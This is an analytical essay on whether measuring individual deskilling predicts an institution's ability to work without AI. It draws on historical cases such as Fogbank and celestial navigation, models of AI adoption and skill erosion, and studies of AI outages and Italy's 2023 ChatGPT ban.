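
Machines took over skilled work long before AI did, and organisations have sometimes found that they could no longer do things they once did routinely. But individual and institutional skill losses have each happened without the other. If they had always happened together, a survey of individual skills would be a useful proxy for institutional losses, even without a good account of how one leads to the other.

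### Deskilled jobs and deskilled people

Harry Braverman started the modern debate about deskilling with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers make labour cheaper and easier to control by separating the planning of work from carrying it out. For example, a machinist might once have decided for himself how to cut a part, but under the engineer Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" he followed instructions from a planning office. Braverman thought that the same was happening to office work, and that most jobs would need less skill as a result.

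Braverman was mainly describing the skill that jobs require, whereas deskilling here means a person's loss of skill. A machinist who moves to a simpler job doesn't immediately forget how to do the old one. On Braverman's account, the firm also keeps the knowledge, which moves from the workshop to the planning office. So even if he was right about every workshop in the United States, the firms may have been as capable as before. An agency that hands its decisions to an outside company's AI is at greater risk of losing capacity, since it may not keep the knowledge at all.

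In 1983, the sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the evidence and distinguished changes in the content of jobs from changes in the mix of jobs. Case studies of particular trades often found that the content had become less skilled. Studies of the whole workforce tended to find little overall change, or a slight rise in skill. Both can be right, as a made-up economy of 100 workers shows:

| Job | Skill needed before | Skill needed after | Workers before | Workers after |
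|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 40 | 36 | 80 | 40 |
| Technician | 80 | 72 | 20 | 60 |
| Whole economy | 48 on average | 57.6 on average | 100 | 100 |

Both jobs need 10 percent less skill than before, but the average skill required rises by 20 percent because 40 people move from clerical to technical work. If nobody had changed jobs, the average would have fallen to 43.2.

Neither the falling skill figures for each job nor the rising average shows whether this economy could return to its old way of doing clerical work. That would take 80 people with a skill level of 40, and there are now 40 clerks in jobs that need a level of only 36. Some of the new technicians may remember their old work, but the table doesn't show how many.

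### Four possible outcomes

Particular institutions provide a more direct test. Suppose that a few years before each of the events below, someone had tested everyone then doing the relevant work and compared the results with earlier ones. That would be much better evidence than signs in conversations. There are four possible outcomes:

| Did people lose the skill? | Did the institution lose capacity? | What the survey would have given | Example |
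|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A correct warning | US Navy officers navigating by the stars |
| Yes, in part | Not in normal operation | A false alarm about normal operation | Airline pilots flying by hand |
| No | Yes | No warning of a real loss | Making Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads |
| No | No | No warning, correctly | Merchant officers navigating by the stars |

None of these cases involves current AI systems, and they are well known partly because something went wrong or someone feared it would. An institution that loses a skill and never needs it again rarely attracts an official inquiry. The cases can therefore show how the proxy might fail, but not how often it does.

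### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The plant that made Fogbank in the 1980s had closed in the 1990s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, only a small pilot plant remained, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

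In 2000, NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But it opened the new plant about a year late, which halved the two years it had allowed for relearning the process. It also took money away from the pilot plant for a while, and dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA's review of an earlier refurbishment had found that such confidence is often misplaced.

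In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to work on a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice.

A survey of skills at NNSA's plants in the late 1990s probably wouldn't have revealed the gap. Most of the people working there had never made Fogbank, so their skill at making it couldn't have declined. Most of those who had made it were gone and wouldn't have been surveyed. Someone who went through a list of the materials in each warhead and asked who could make them would have found the gap quickly.

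NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In its official answers, which appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributes the trouble to rebuilding a complex production line from scratch after the decision to close the old one, and accepts that losing experienced staff made this harder. The Center has argued that GAO's findings show terrible management rather than a lack of technical expertise.

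Much of this is right, since GAO itself observed that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. But NNSA needed two years of practice because it no longer had people who could start production right away. Better management could have restored the ability in time, but NNSA had still lost it.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the bad batches, drawing on a 2009 article in a journal published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design US warheads. With most of the original staff unavailable, NNSA's engineers rebuilt the process from historical records. Their material was purer than the original and didn't work properly, because the warhead depended on the old impurity. They then had to change the process to restore the impurity.

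If the original workers didn't know that the impurity mattered, testing them every year wouldn't have revealed that it did. They could have kept making good Fogbank without knowing why it was good, as long as nobody changed the equipment or the purification method. Part of what NNSA lost may therefore have been something nobody ever knew.

NNSA was luckier with the B61 bomb, which contained a plastic that the agency no longer made. Its attempt to develop an alternative failed and added $11 million to the cost. It then took the old plastic from B61s it was dismantling. It finished on schedule, helped by a relaxed military requirement and a cut of about two-thirds in the number of bombs, although the bombs didn't meet all the programme's objectives. NNSA could do much of the job without recovering the lost ability because it had a stock of old parts.

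One person's lack of skill also mattered in the B61 programme. Air Force officials told GAO that the officer in charge of day-to-day oversight lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. The Air Force didn't raise the missing tests until NNSA had completed most of its testing and was preparing for full production. The average result of even a perfect survey of Air Force officers would not have revealed this one officer's lack of expertise.

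### Can a country forget how to design a bomb?

Fogbank is a single material, but some researchers have argued that a whole field of weapons expertise could disappear. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) reasoned that designing a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words or equations. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, this knowledge would be lost when they died. Anyone who later wanted such weapons would have textbooks but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

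The first designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the task. By early 1943, physicists had the basic idea of the bomb and knew most of the nuclear physics. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Within three years, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. They had to learn how to shape plutonium, mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and set it off at all points of a sphere at virtually the same moment.

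Countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb found that a description wasn't enough. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the design. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their argument, points out that Soviet designers still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. A few experienced people apparently couldn't bring with them what an organisation of thousands had learned.

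Missing know-how explains only part of the Soviet delay, since the country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. These copyists were also newcomers, whereas a laboratory whose designers had all retired would still have its buildings, test results and software, so it might recover faster. Fogbank is better evidence about recovery, because it involved an institution trying to repeat its own work.

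US designers insisted that they still needed human judgement, even though by the late 1980s they used programs of up to a million lines to predict how a nuclear weapon would behave. The designers MacKenzie quotes thought these programs explained at best 95 percent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 percent. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and the designers didn't know why. They checked and adjusted the programs against nuclear tests.

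In 1995, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers, and that the number was shrinking fast. Counting these designers would have given a warning, but measuring their average skill would not have, because those who remained might have been as good as ever.

It's still hard to say whether the warning was right. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992 and turned to refurbishing its existing weapons. According to TWZ, a senior defence official said in 2020 that a planned new warhead, the W93, would draw on designs from past nuclear tests and need no new tests. So today's designers may never have to show whether they can do what earlier designers did, and the case doesn't fit any of the four groups.

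### Navigating by the stars

A navigator can find a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant and working through tables. Satellite navigation is easier and far more accurate. The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement to learn the older method in the late 1990s and started teaching it again in 2015. By then, the Navy was worried that an enemy could jam satellite signals or attack a ship's computers.

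A survey of naval officers in 2010 would have correctly indicated that the Navy had lost some of its fallback capacity. Many older officers would have been out of practice (deskilling), and many younger ones would never have learned (never-skilling). The Navy could still navigate without satellites, because ships also have inertial systems, which track the ship's own movement, and can use radar and landmarks near the coast.

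The Navy hardly needed a survey to find this out, however, because it had cancelled the lessons itself. A survey would also have given much the same results in 2005 as in 2014, even though the Navy had come to think it was more likely to lose its satellites. A skill survey can't show when a level of skill that used to be adequate has become dangerous.

Merchant officers had satellite navigation too, but international training standards still required them to learn to navigate by the stars, and the US Merchant Marine Academy never stopped teaching it. Neither the officers nor their industry lost the ability, at least at a basic level. A new tool doesn't have to cause a loss if people still need the old skill to qualify.

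This probably also made recovery easier for the Navy, because it could draw on textbooks, tables and people who still taught the method. A student can also check her answer against a satellite fix within seconds. NNSA's engineers had no such check on their early batches of Fogbank, and their written records left out something essential.

### Flying by hand

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades and fly most of a typical flight on autopilot. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert because its analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Later that year, it issued a rule requiring more training in manual flying, including how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

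In 2016, the US transportation department's inspector general criticised the FAA for not knowing how often airline pilots flew by hand. Even that figure would have been only a proxy for skill. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand quite well, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

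The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier. But it does show that a survey's results can depend heavily on which skill it measures, since the results would have been fairly reassuring for how steadily pilots hold a course but not for how well they work out where they are.

US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash from February 2009 until January 2025, so the second result was not a sign that they were becoming less able to fly people safely in normal operation. Automation presumably prevented more errors than it caused, and better aircraft and training helped too. Airlines also don't depend only on one pilot's manual skill, since each flight has a second pilot, checklists, and air traffic controllers who can help.

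The same survey could still have been right about fallback capacity. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the plane and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. This was one flight among many millions, so it barely affects the overall accident rate, but airlines need pilots who can fly without automation in this kind of emergency.

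French investigators found that the two co-pilots at the controls had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane. Their case looks more like never-skilling than deskilling, so a survey comparing their skills with their own earlier skills might have found no decline.

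## Does average skill predict whether a population can return to working without AI?

The US Navy could go back to teaching navigation by the stars partly because other people had never stopped practising it. As with the two benefits offices that had the same average test score, the average skill of all navigators wouldn't have shown that some people still had this skill. Several mathematical models from 2026 examine how much the spread of skill matters when each person chooses whether to work with AI.

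Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, describes a population in which everyone does the same kind of task. Each person has a skill, s, between 0 and 1, which is the quality of the work they can do without AI. Someone who works alone earns s. Someone who works with AI earns the same as every other AI user, whatever their own skill:

earnings with AI = b − c × x

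Here b is the benefit of AI-assisted work, x is the share of people who use AI, and c measures crowding, the loss of value when many people produce similar work. Crowding matters more to novelists than to an unemployment agency, which wants similar claims to get similar decisions. Lambiotte leaves crowding out of most of the analysis, and so do the examples below.

Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI:

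- without AI, s changes at the rate λ_H × (1 − s)
- with AI, s changes at the rate −λ_A × s

λ_H is the speed of relearning and λ_A the speed of erosion. Lambiotte usually sets both to a fifth of the rate at which people reconsider how they work. If they reconsider about once a week, which is Lambiotte's illustration rather than a measurement, someone who has lost all her skill regains 63 percent of it after five weeks of working alone.

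A person reconsidering whether to work with AI looks at one randomly chosen peer. If the peer has made the other choice, the person may copy them, and is more likely to if the peer earns more. The person sees the peer's earnings but doesn't work out what they would earn themselves after switching. An AI user who copies an expert working without AI therefore has to rely on her own eroded skill.

Averaged over the whole population, these choices give an equation for the spread of AI:

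rate of change of x = λ_R × β × x × (1 − x) × (b − m_H)

λ_R is how often people reconsider, β is how strongly earnings influence them, and m_H is the mean skill of the people who work without AI. As long as some people work each way, everything before the last bracket is positive. AI use therefore grows when b is higher than the mean skill of non-users and shrinks when it is lower. The skill of AI users doesn't appear in the equation, because they aren't currently earning anything from it.

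### Two populations with the same average

Suppose half of a population uses AI and b is 0.6. In one version, non-users have a skill of 0.9 and AI users have 0.1. In the other, everyone has a skill of 0.5. Average skill is 0.5 in both versions.

With Lambiotte's value of 0.8 for β, AI use in the first population changes at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.06, so it starts to fall by about six percentage points a week. In the second population, the last bracket is 0.6 − 0.5, so AI use starts to rise by two percentage points a week.

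After these first steps, the fall in the first population could slow or reverse, because people who give up AI bring a skill of 0.1 with them and lower the average among non-users. Lambiotte therefore simulated whole populations until everyone worked the same way. In one set of simulations, 70 percent of people started with AI, b was 0.6, and each person had a skill of either 1 or 0. Populations with the same mean skill of 0.6 ended in opposite states. According to the boundary Lambiotte fitted to the results, a population usually gives up AI if 83 percent of its non-users and 50 percent of its AI users are skilled, but everyone usually ends up using AI if 37 percent of non-users and 70 percent of AI users are skilled.

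AI users' skill matters in the long run because they keep what is left of it if they return to working without AI. But it erodes until they switch, so a unit of skill held by a non-user had about three times as much influence on the outcome as a unit held by a user. The spread of skill among non-users also matters, because the least skilled adopt AI first, which raises the average skill of the remaining non-users.

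Mean skill still has some predictive value. In the most evenly balanced set of simulations, always guessing the more common outcome was right 55 percent of the time. Predicting from the best cut-off for mean skill was right 81 percent of the time, and a calculation that followed both groups' averages and spreads was right 97 percent of the time. However, Lambiotte found the cut-off from simulated populations whose outcomes were already known, and nobody has a comparable set of real societies.

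### Why leaving AI is harder than adopting it

In a population of experts, everyone has a skill of 1, so a lone AI user attracts imitators only if b is above 1. If skills never eroded, the population would return to working without AI as soon as b fell below 1. With erosion, a population that relies fully on AI returns only when b falls below about 0.32, or about 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast.

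The return threshold is lower because anyone who leaves AI starts with no skill. Lambiotte calls such a person a holdout. Her skill grows while she works alone, but each time she reconsiders, she may see an AI user earning more and go back to AI. Working alone spreads only if each holdout converts more than one other person, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when her average skill while holding out is higher than b. At the threshold, she holds out for two weeks on the illustrative timescale. At the slower relearning speed, she regains about a third of her skill in that time, which is close to where the threshold lies.

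The speed of erosion doesn't change either threshold, because people who have lost all their skill start from zero however long the loss took. But when skills erode faster, a mixed population tips into full reliance at a lower level of AI use. When b is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust to how people work, the tipping point is 71 percent AI use if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them, and 48 percent if they erode twice as fast.

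A deskilling signal is meant to detect skill loss, but in Lambiotte's model, whether a population can return to working without AI depends on relearning, which the signal doesn't measure.

### How a temporary advantage can lock people in

Between the two thresholds, a fully reliant population stays reliant and a population of experts stays independent, so a temporary change can have a permanent effect.

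Lambiotte simulated this by starting with populations that mostly worked alone while the benefit, b, was 0.6. The benefit then rose to 1.2, as it might if a provider cut its prices, and later returned to 0.6. Whenever people reconsidered how to work, they had a 2 percent chance of choosing at random, so a few were always trying the other way of working. When the higher benefit lasted 15 weeks, none of the 20 simulated populations remained reliant on AI afterward. At 16 weeks, 30 percent did, and from 17 weeks, all did.

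While AI is cheap, its users earn more than any expert, so people adopt it and their skills erode. Once the price goes back up, an expert could easily beat 0.6, but few experts are left. Someone starting from nothing needs four to five weeks alone to reach 0.6, and the average holdout gives up in less than two. Most people would be better off after a few bad weeks, but they see only what others earn now.

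Economists call this kind of obstacle a switching cost. It usually arises when people adopt a technology, for instance because they have to buy equipment or retrain. Here, adopting AI has no switching cost, but leaving it has a large one that grows the longer someone has used AI. The faster skills erode, the less time the advantage needs to last. This critical duration fell from 37 weeks at the slowest rate of erosion that Lambiotte tested to 11 weeks at the fastest. These figures depend on an invented timescale, so they aren't a forecast for any real price cut.

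The result doesn't depend on imitation. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a single person who relies more on a tool as her competence falls. She loses her competence once the tool's availability rises above 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but regains it only when availability drops to about 0.38. Solé, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, also find lock-in when they model AI use as spreading like an infection.

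### The same average with different spreads

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely people's skills can vary around the same average. Its model is slightly earlier than Lambiotte's and has nearly the same components, though the two were developed independently. In it, ρ (rho) is the ratio of how quickly skills adapt to how quickly people change their way of working. When ρ is low, people switch back and forth before their skills change much. When it is high, they keep to one way of working long enough to become experts or lose nearly all their skill.

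The table applies their formulas, which are approximate, to a settled population in which 40 percent of people use AI.

| ρ | Mean skill, everyone | Mean skill, non-users | Mean skill, AI users | Standard deviation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

In the first row, nearly everyone is moderately skilled. In the last row, most people have either nearly full skill or almost none, and hardly anyone is near the average. One population could therefore have enough experts to perform a function when the other does not.

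Which row is realistic depends on how fast skills fade. Krakauer fitted a curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of unused skills and got a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills. At that rate, ρ is about 0.2 if a person's choice typically lasts two weeks and about 5 if it lasts a year. Offices tend to keep software for years, which would put many workplaces at the polarised end. But the studies measured loss after a period of training, and an adjudicator with 17 years' experience may forget far more slowly.

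Polarisation has an advantage in this model because people who keep working without AI stay skilled and earn well, so others copy them. When Frigerio and colleagues gave everyone the average skill, they found that a population could get stuck in either state when b was between 0.33 and 0.92. When they allowed for the difference in skill between users and non-users, the range narrowed to between 0.79 and 0.96, and simulations of individuals supported the narrower range. Using the average here overstates the risk of lock-in and hides the division between experts and dependent users.

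*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also models a population that becomes polarised, but through a different mechanism. In its model, people choose how much effort to make, the AI is sometimes wrong, and some people are better than others at judging its output. Those who start with an advantage can then make more effort and gain even more skill.

### When people need skill to regain skill

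Lambiotte and Frigerio and colleagues both assume that people with the least skill improve fastest when they practise. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that learning also requires some existing skill. Their equation for human capability, H, is

rate of change of H = α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning, and β is the speed of forgetting. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person and when other people delegate. The 0.01 represents a small capacity to learn from nothing, for example through schools. If people stop delegating, someone with a capability of 0.5 improves about 25 times as fast as someone with none.

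This changes which of the two earlier populations looks better off. Suppose everyone stops using AI and practises. By this equation, average skill initially rises at 0.255 × α in the population where everyone starts at 0.5, but at only 0.095 × α in the one split between 0.9 and 0.1, because its experts have little left to learn and its novices learn slowly. By Lambiotte's equation, both averages would recover at the same speed. The split population is therefore more likely to turn away from AI in one model and slower to recover in the other. Neither model includes experts teaching novices, which might matter more than either effect.

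Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their own test of recovery times is less alarming. When they made the small starting capacity 25 times smaller, cutting it from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery took only 2.8 times as long, rising from 28.0 to 77.8 units of the model's time. Learning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns.

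They also find that average human capability falls steeply as AI improves. It settles at 0.59 when the AI is 85 percent as capable as a human expert, and at 0.16 when the AI is 90 percent as capable. They describe this threshold as a hypothesis.

Unlike the two models of imitation, this one is fitted to data, but the fit is weaker evidence than it may appear. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate that reproduced a single published figure, which any decay curve could do. The figures are also questionable measures of forgetting, since they include the exam scores of Bastani's students and the failures of airline pilots in a simulator, neither of which compares people with their own earlier performance.

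In a broader comparison, the researchers compared the model with 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet use as a measure of delegation. The model matched the scores well with only three parameters, but this doesn't show that the internet caused the declines, and nearly all of the period was before current AI assistants. The researchers accept that the existing evidence doesn't test the threshold or the slow recovery.

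### What the models leave out

These models all describe individuals' choices and skills, and none includes an institution. The people in Lambiotte's model are identical, can meet anyone in the population, and perform equally well with AI whether or not they have any skill. The last assumption is doubtful for adjudicators, who need skill to correct a bad draft. When Lambiotte let skill improve AI-assisted work too, the range of b in which a population could get stuck shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 in the strongest case tested.

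In most agencies, a manager decides whether staff use AI. If she told everyone to work without it, holdouts couldn't go back to using AI after two weeks, and by Lambiotte's equation even people who started with no skill would pass a skill level of 0.6 within five weeks. An agency could therefore escape a trap that its staff could not escape individually. It could also make the trap worse by cutting the staff it would need to return to working without AI.

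The models have no specialised roles, so they can't represent an agency that depends on three people who understand an obscure rule. They also leave out records, although a good manual could make a rusty caseworker less likely to give up when she first works without AI. Frigerio and colleagues include a minimum skill level that AI use can't erode, and find that a high enough minimum prevents lock-in. Records might have a similar effect.

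Returning to work without AI also differs from coping with an outage. In Lambiotte's model, AI remains available, and a return means that people stop choosing it. If AI suddenly disappeared, everyone would have to work without it, and both of the earlier populations would produce an average of 0.5 per person on the first day. Mean skill is therefore the right measure for an outage when the work is simple and total output is the sum of what each person produces.

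### What an indicator should include

An indicator of whether people could stop relying on AI should report more than average skill. It should include the share of people who use AI, the average skill of users and non-users separately, and the spread of skill within each group. Frigerio and colleagues also recommend measuring how long people keep using AI or keep working without it, because when people rarely switch, the two groups' skills have more time to diverge.

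An assistant's conversations are a poor source for the most important of these figures because they come only from people who use it. In the table, the average skill of AI users falls from 0.58 to 0.15 while the average for everyone stays at 0.60. A provider that measured its users' skill perfectly would conclude that the last population was in far worse condition than the first, and would miss the non-users with a skill of 0.90. Someone would have to find and test those non-users separately. Many caseworkers will use AI for one task but not another, so the tests should also treat each task separately.

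Relearning should be tested separately. An agency could ask volunteers to stop using AI for two months and give them a short claim to decide every week. If the volunteers who were least skilled at the start improved fastest, the results would favour the learning equation Lambiotte uses. If those volunteers barely improved for the first few weeks, the results would favour the one Park and colleagues use. The agency should test veterans and recent recruits separately, because Krakauer distinguishes lost skills from those that are only temporarily inaccessible, and a veteran may quickly recover something that a recruit has yet to learn.

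## What happens when AI is suddenly unavailable?

Outages and bans are the closest thing to a direct test of fallback capacity because they take AI away from people who haven't chosen to give it up. Outages are common. The registry of AI outages in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) includes 709 disruptions at 17 companies between January 2025 and October 2026, each lasting from an hour to a day. At least one of these companies was having such a disruption about 14 percent of the time.

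### Support agents who lost their suggestions

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI system that suggested replies during chats. With the system, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. It occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The company that supplied the system kept reports on the worst failures, so the researchers could see how agents performed during them.

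Chats were about 10 to 15 percent shorter when the system was working than before the agents had it, and still 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages. This doesn't mean that agents did better without the suggestions, because outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and customers may have had different problems then.

During outages, agents who lost the system after a month were not much faster than before they'd had it, but agents who lost it after three months were, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. The gain appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

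NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of this research, presents the result as evidence that the system didn't deskill the workforce. That seems fair for speed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, and a short chat may be a bad one. The agents also kept practising, since they followed only 38 percent of the suggestions on average and were responsible for every reply. A caseworker who signs finished decisions gets far less practice. The comparison is with agents' speed before they had AI, so it reveals little about agents who had it from their first day.

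### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted four weeks. Two teams studied its effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and reached different conclusions.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. Its main measure was whether a user produced any output on a given day, which about 23 percent did. The ban had no significant overall effect on this measure, but it made Italian users about 30 percent less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported fault. Users with newer accounts became more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT had been distracting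 them or wasting their time with wrong answers.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before Italy's ban, four during it and four after. They measured output by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Users in Italy produced 6.4 percent less during the ban than similar users in France and Portugal, then returned to their earlier level. Output fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

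Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effect, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. But their own weekly figures show that Italian output was already 7.9 percent lower in the first week of the ban than in the week before, and that first week includes the four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. If a programmer makes five changes in a day instead of ten, Bonabi and colleagues' count falls by half, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure stays the same. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted actions. The two teams also used different comparison countries and definitions of inexperience. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group includes anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, so some had been members for six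 years.

In the eight weeks before the ban, while ChatGPT was still available, Italian output relative to the other countries varied by as much as 8 percent. A four-day baseline is therefore unreliable for detecting a 6 percent fall. The 6.4 percent figure is also less certain because Italians had been relatively productive in February. Averaging the weekly estimates gives a fall of only about 4 percent compared with the four weeks just before the ban. A small fall still seems more likely than none, because output recovered when ChatGPT returned.

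An earlier draft shows how much such results can depend on the data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, used hourly data on about 8,000 professional users and reported that output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days. Their 2024 paper replaces that draft.

Even a perfect study of this ban wouldn't show how people work without any AI, because GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was still available, and searches in Italy jumped for services that hide a user's location and so could get around the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2 percent on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent on those in other languages. They conclude that few people switched to Copilot. The difference is too uncertain to disprove this, but a smaller fall in the supported languages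 is what one would expect if some people did switch.

### Keeping a system running and changing it

Wu's study of automated trading on Ethereum separates two abilities that the other studies combine: building new trading programs and running existing ones. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, and it records both the release of new programs and the trades that existing programs make. Wu could therefore see whether an AI outage stopped the building, the trading, or both.

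For the main estimate, Wu used outages at OpenAI and Anthropic and followed 8,997 Ethereum addresses, which are accounts controlled by people or firms. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 times its usual level (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). It was 0.82 times the usual level one day later, 0.66 two days later and 1.23 three days later. Wu's explanation for the second dip is that an outage delays both programs in final testing, which were due for release that day, and programs still being written, which were due two days later.

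Some of these releases may have been late rather than lost. Over the first three days, the shortfall totals 0.85 of a normal day's releasing addresses, and the extra activity on the last day makes up only 0.23 of that. The rest may have come later or not at all, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the rebound could be chance.

Existing programs mostly kept running during AI outages. Arbitrage programs, which profit from price differences between markets, traded at 99% of their usual rate. These programs must act within milliseconds, while a call to a large AI model takes seconds, so their owners can use AI to write them but not to make each trade.

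One reason for caution is that the ledger doesn't show who uses AI. But the same addresses released programs of all kinds at nearly the usual rate (0.94), and more than nine-tenths of those programs had nothing to do with trading, so it's less likely that people were working less that day. The results were also weaker on Base, a second blockchain, where the number of new trading programs didn't fall when Wu counted outages at all 17 companies. One kind of trading did slow down on Ethereum. Liquidations, in which a trader repays part of a loan in return for the borrower's collateral, fell to between 0.22 and 0.51 of their usual rate, depending on the comparison. Liquidations depend on sudden price changes, and Wu doesn't explain the fall.

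An AI outage may not immediately expose an institution's lost capacity. Suppose an unemployment agency uses AI to maintain the software that calculates payments. During an outage, payments go out as usual, so anyone judging the agency's fallback capacity by them would find nothing wrong. But if the legislature extended benefits that week, the agency might have nobody who could change the software. An outage would immediately stop daily work at an agency whose caseworkers use AI to draft every decision.

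An institution can't keep running for long unless it can also make changes. Wu points out that traders have to keep revising their programs as their markets change. An agency's payment software would likewise go out of date the next time the rules changed, so a system that works through a one-day outage might not last a year without AI.

### Why lower output doesn't prove lost skill

People or institutions depend on AI to the extent that they get less done, or do worse work, without it. They can become dependent without losing any skill, as a small diary study illustrates.

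*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using AI chatbots for four working days. The participants wrote at least five diary entries a day and then gave interviews. Several had trouble judging how long tasks would take, and one sometimes worked overtime. Some accepted lower standards. For example, a graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Participants also hesitated to ask other people for help because they didn't want to be a burden, although two who did ask found it more useful than AI.

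Some participants put work off until they could use AI again, which was sensible with only four days to wait. If a claim takes three hours to decide by hand and one hour with AI, a caseworker saves two hours by waiting until AI is back tomorrow, provided the claimant can wait too. If every caseworker does this, the office decides no claims today, even if they could all do so by hand. Oh and colleagues argue that such gaps show how people have reorganised their work around AI, and that we shouldn't treat them as a decline in skill.

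That is a useful warning, but some of their participants may have had a skill problem as well. All ten said that using AI had held back their skills. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". One student had never done her coding assignments without ChatGPT, which is closer to never-skilling than deskilling. She also said she wouldn't have joined the study if an assignment had been due that week. Studies of voluntary breaks from AI may therefore miss the people, or at least the tasks, that depend on it most.

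In Italy, lost skill probably doesn't explain most of the fall in output. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, which left programmers little time to forget what they knew. The newest users may have relied on it for things they hadn't yet learned, or needed a few weeks to find other sources of help.

Steady output doesn't prove that people have kept their skills either. Staff may work overtime, use a different assistant on their own phones, or finish cases that were nearly done when the AI failed. A better test would last longer and record why output changed:

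| Why output fell | What a longer test would probably show |
|---|---|
| People are waiting for the AI | They start few claims at first, but start more once they learn that it won't be back soon |
| The work takes longer by hand | They decide claims correctly but more slowly, however long the test lasts |
| The office has no procedure for working without AI | Output recovers once staff have found the old forms and agreed who does what |
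| People have lost skill | They make mistakes even with plenty of time, but veterans improve quickly with practice |
| People never had the skill | They make mistakes and improve only slowly unless someone teaches them |

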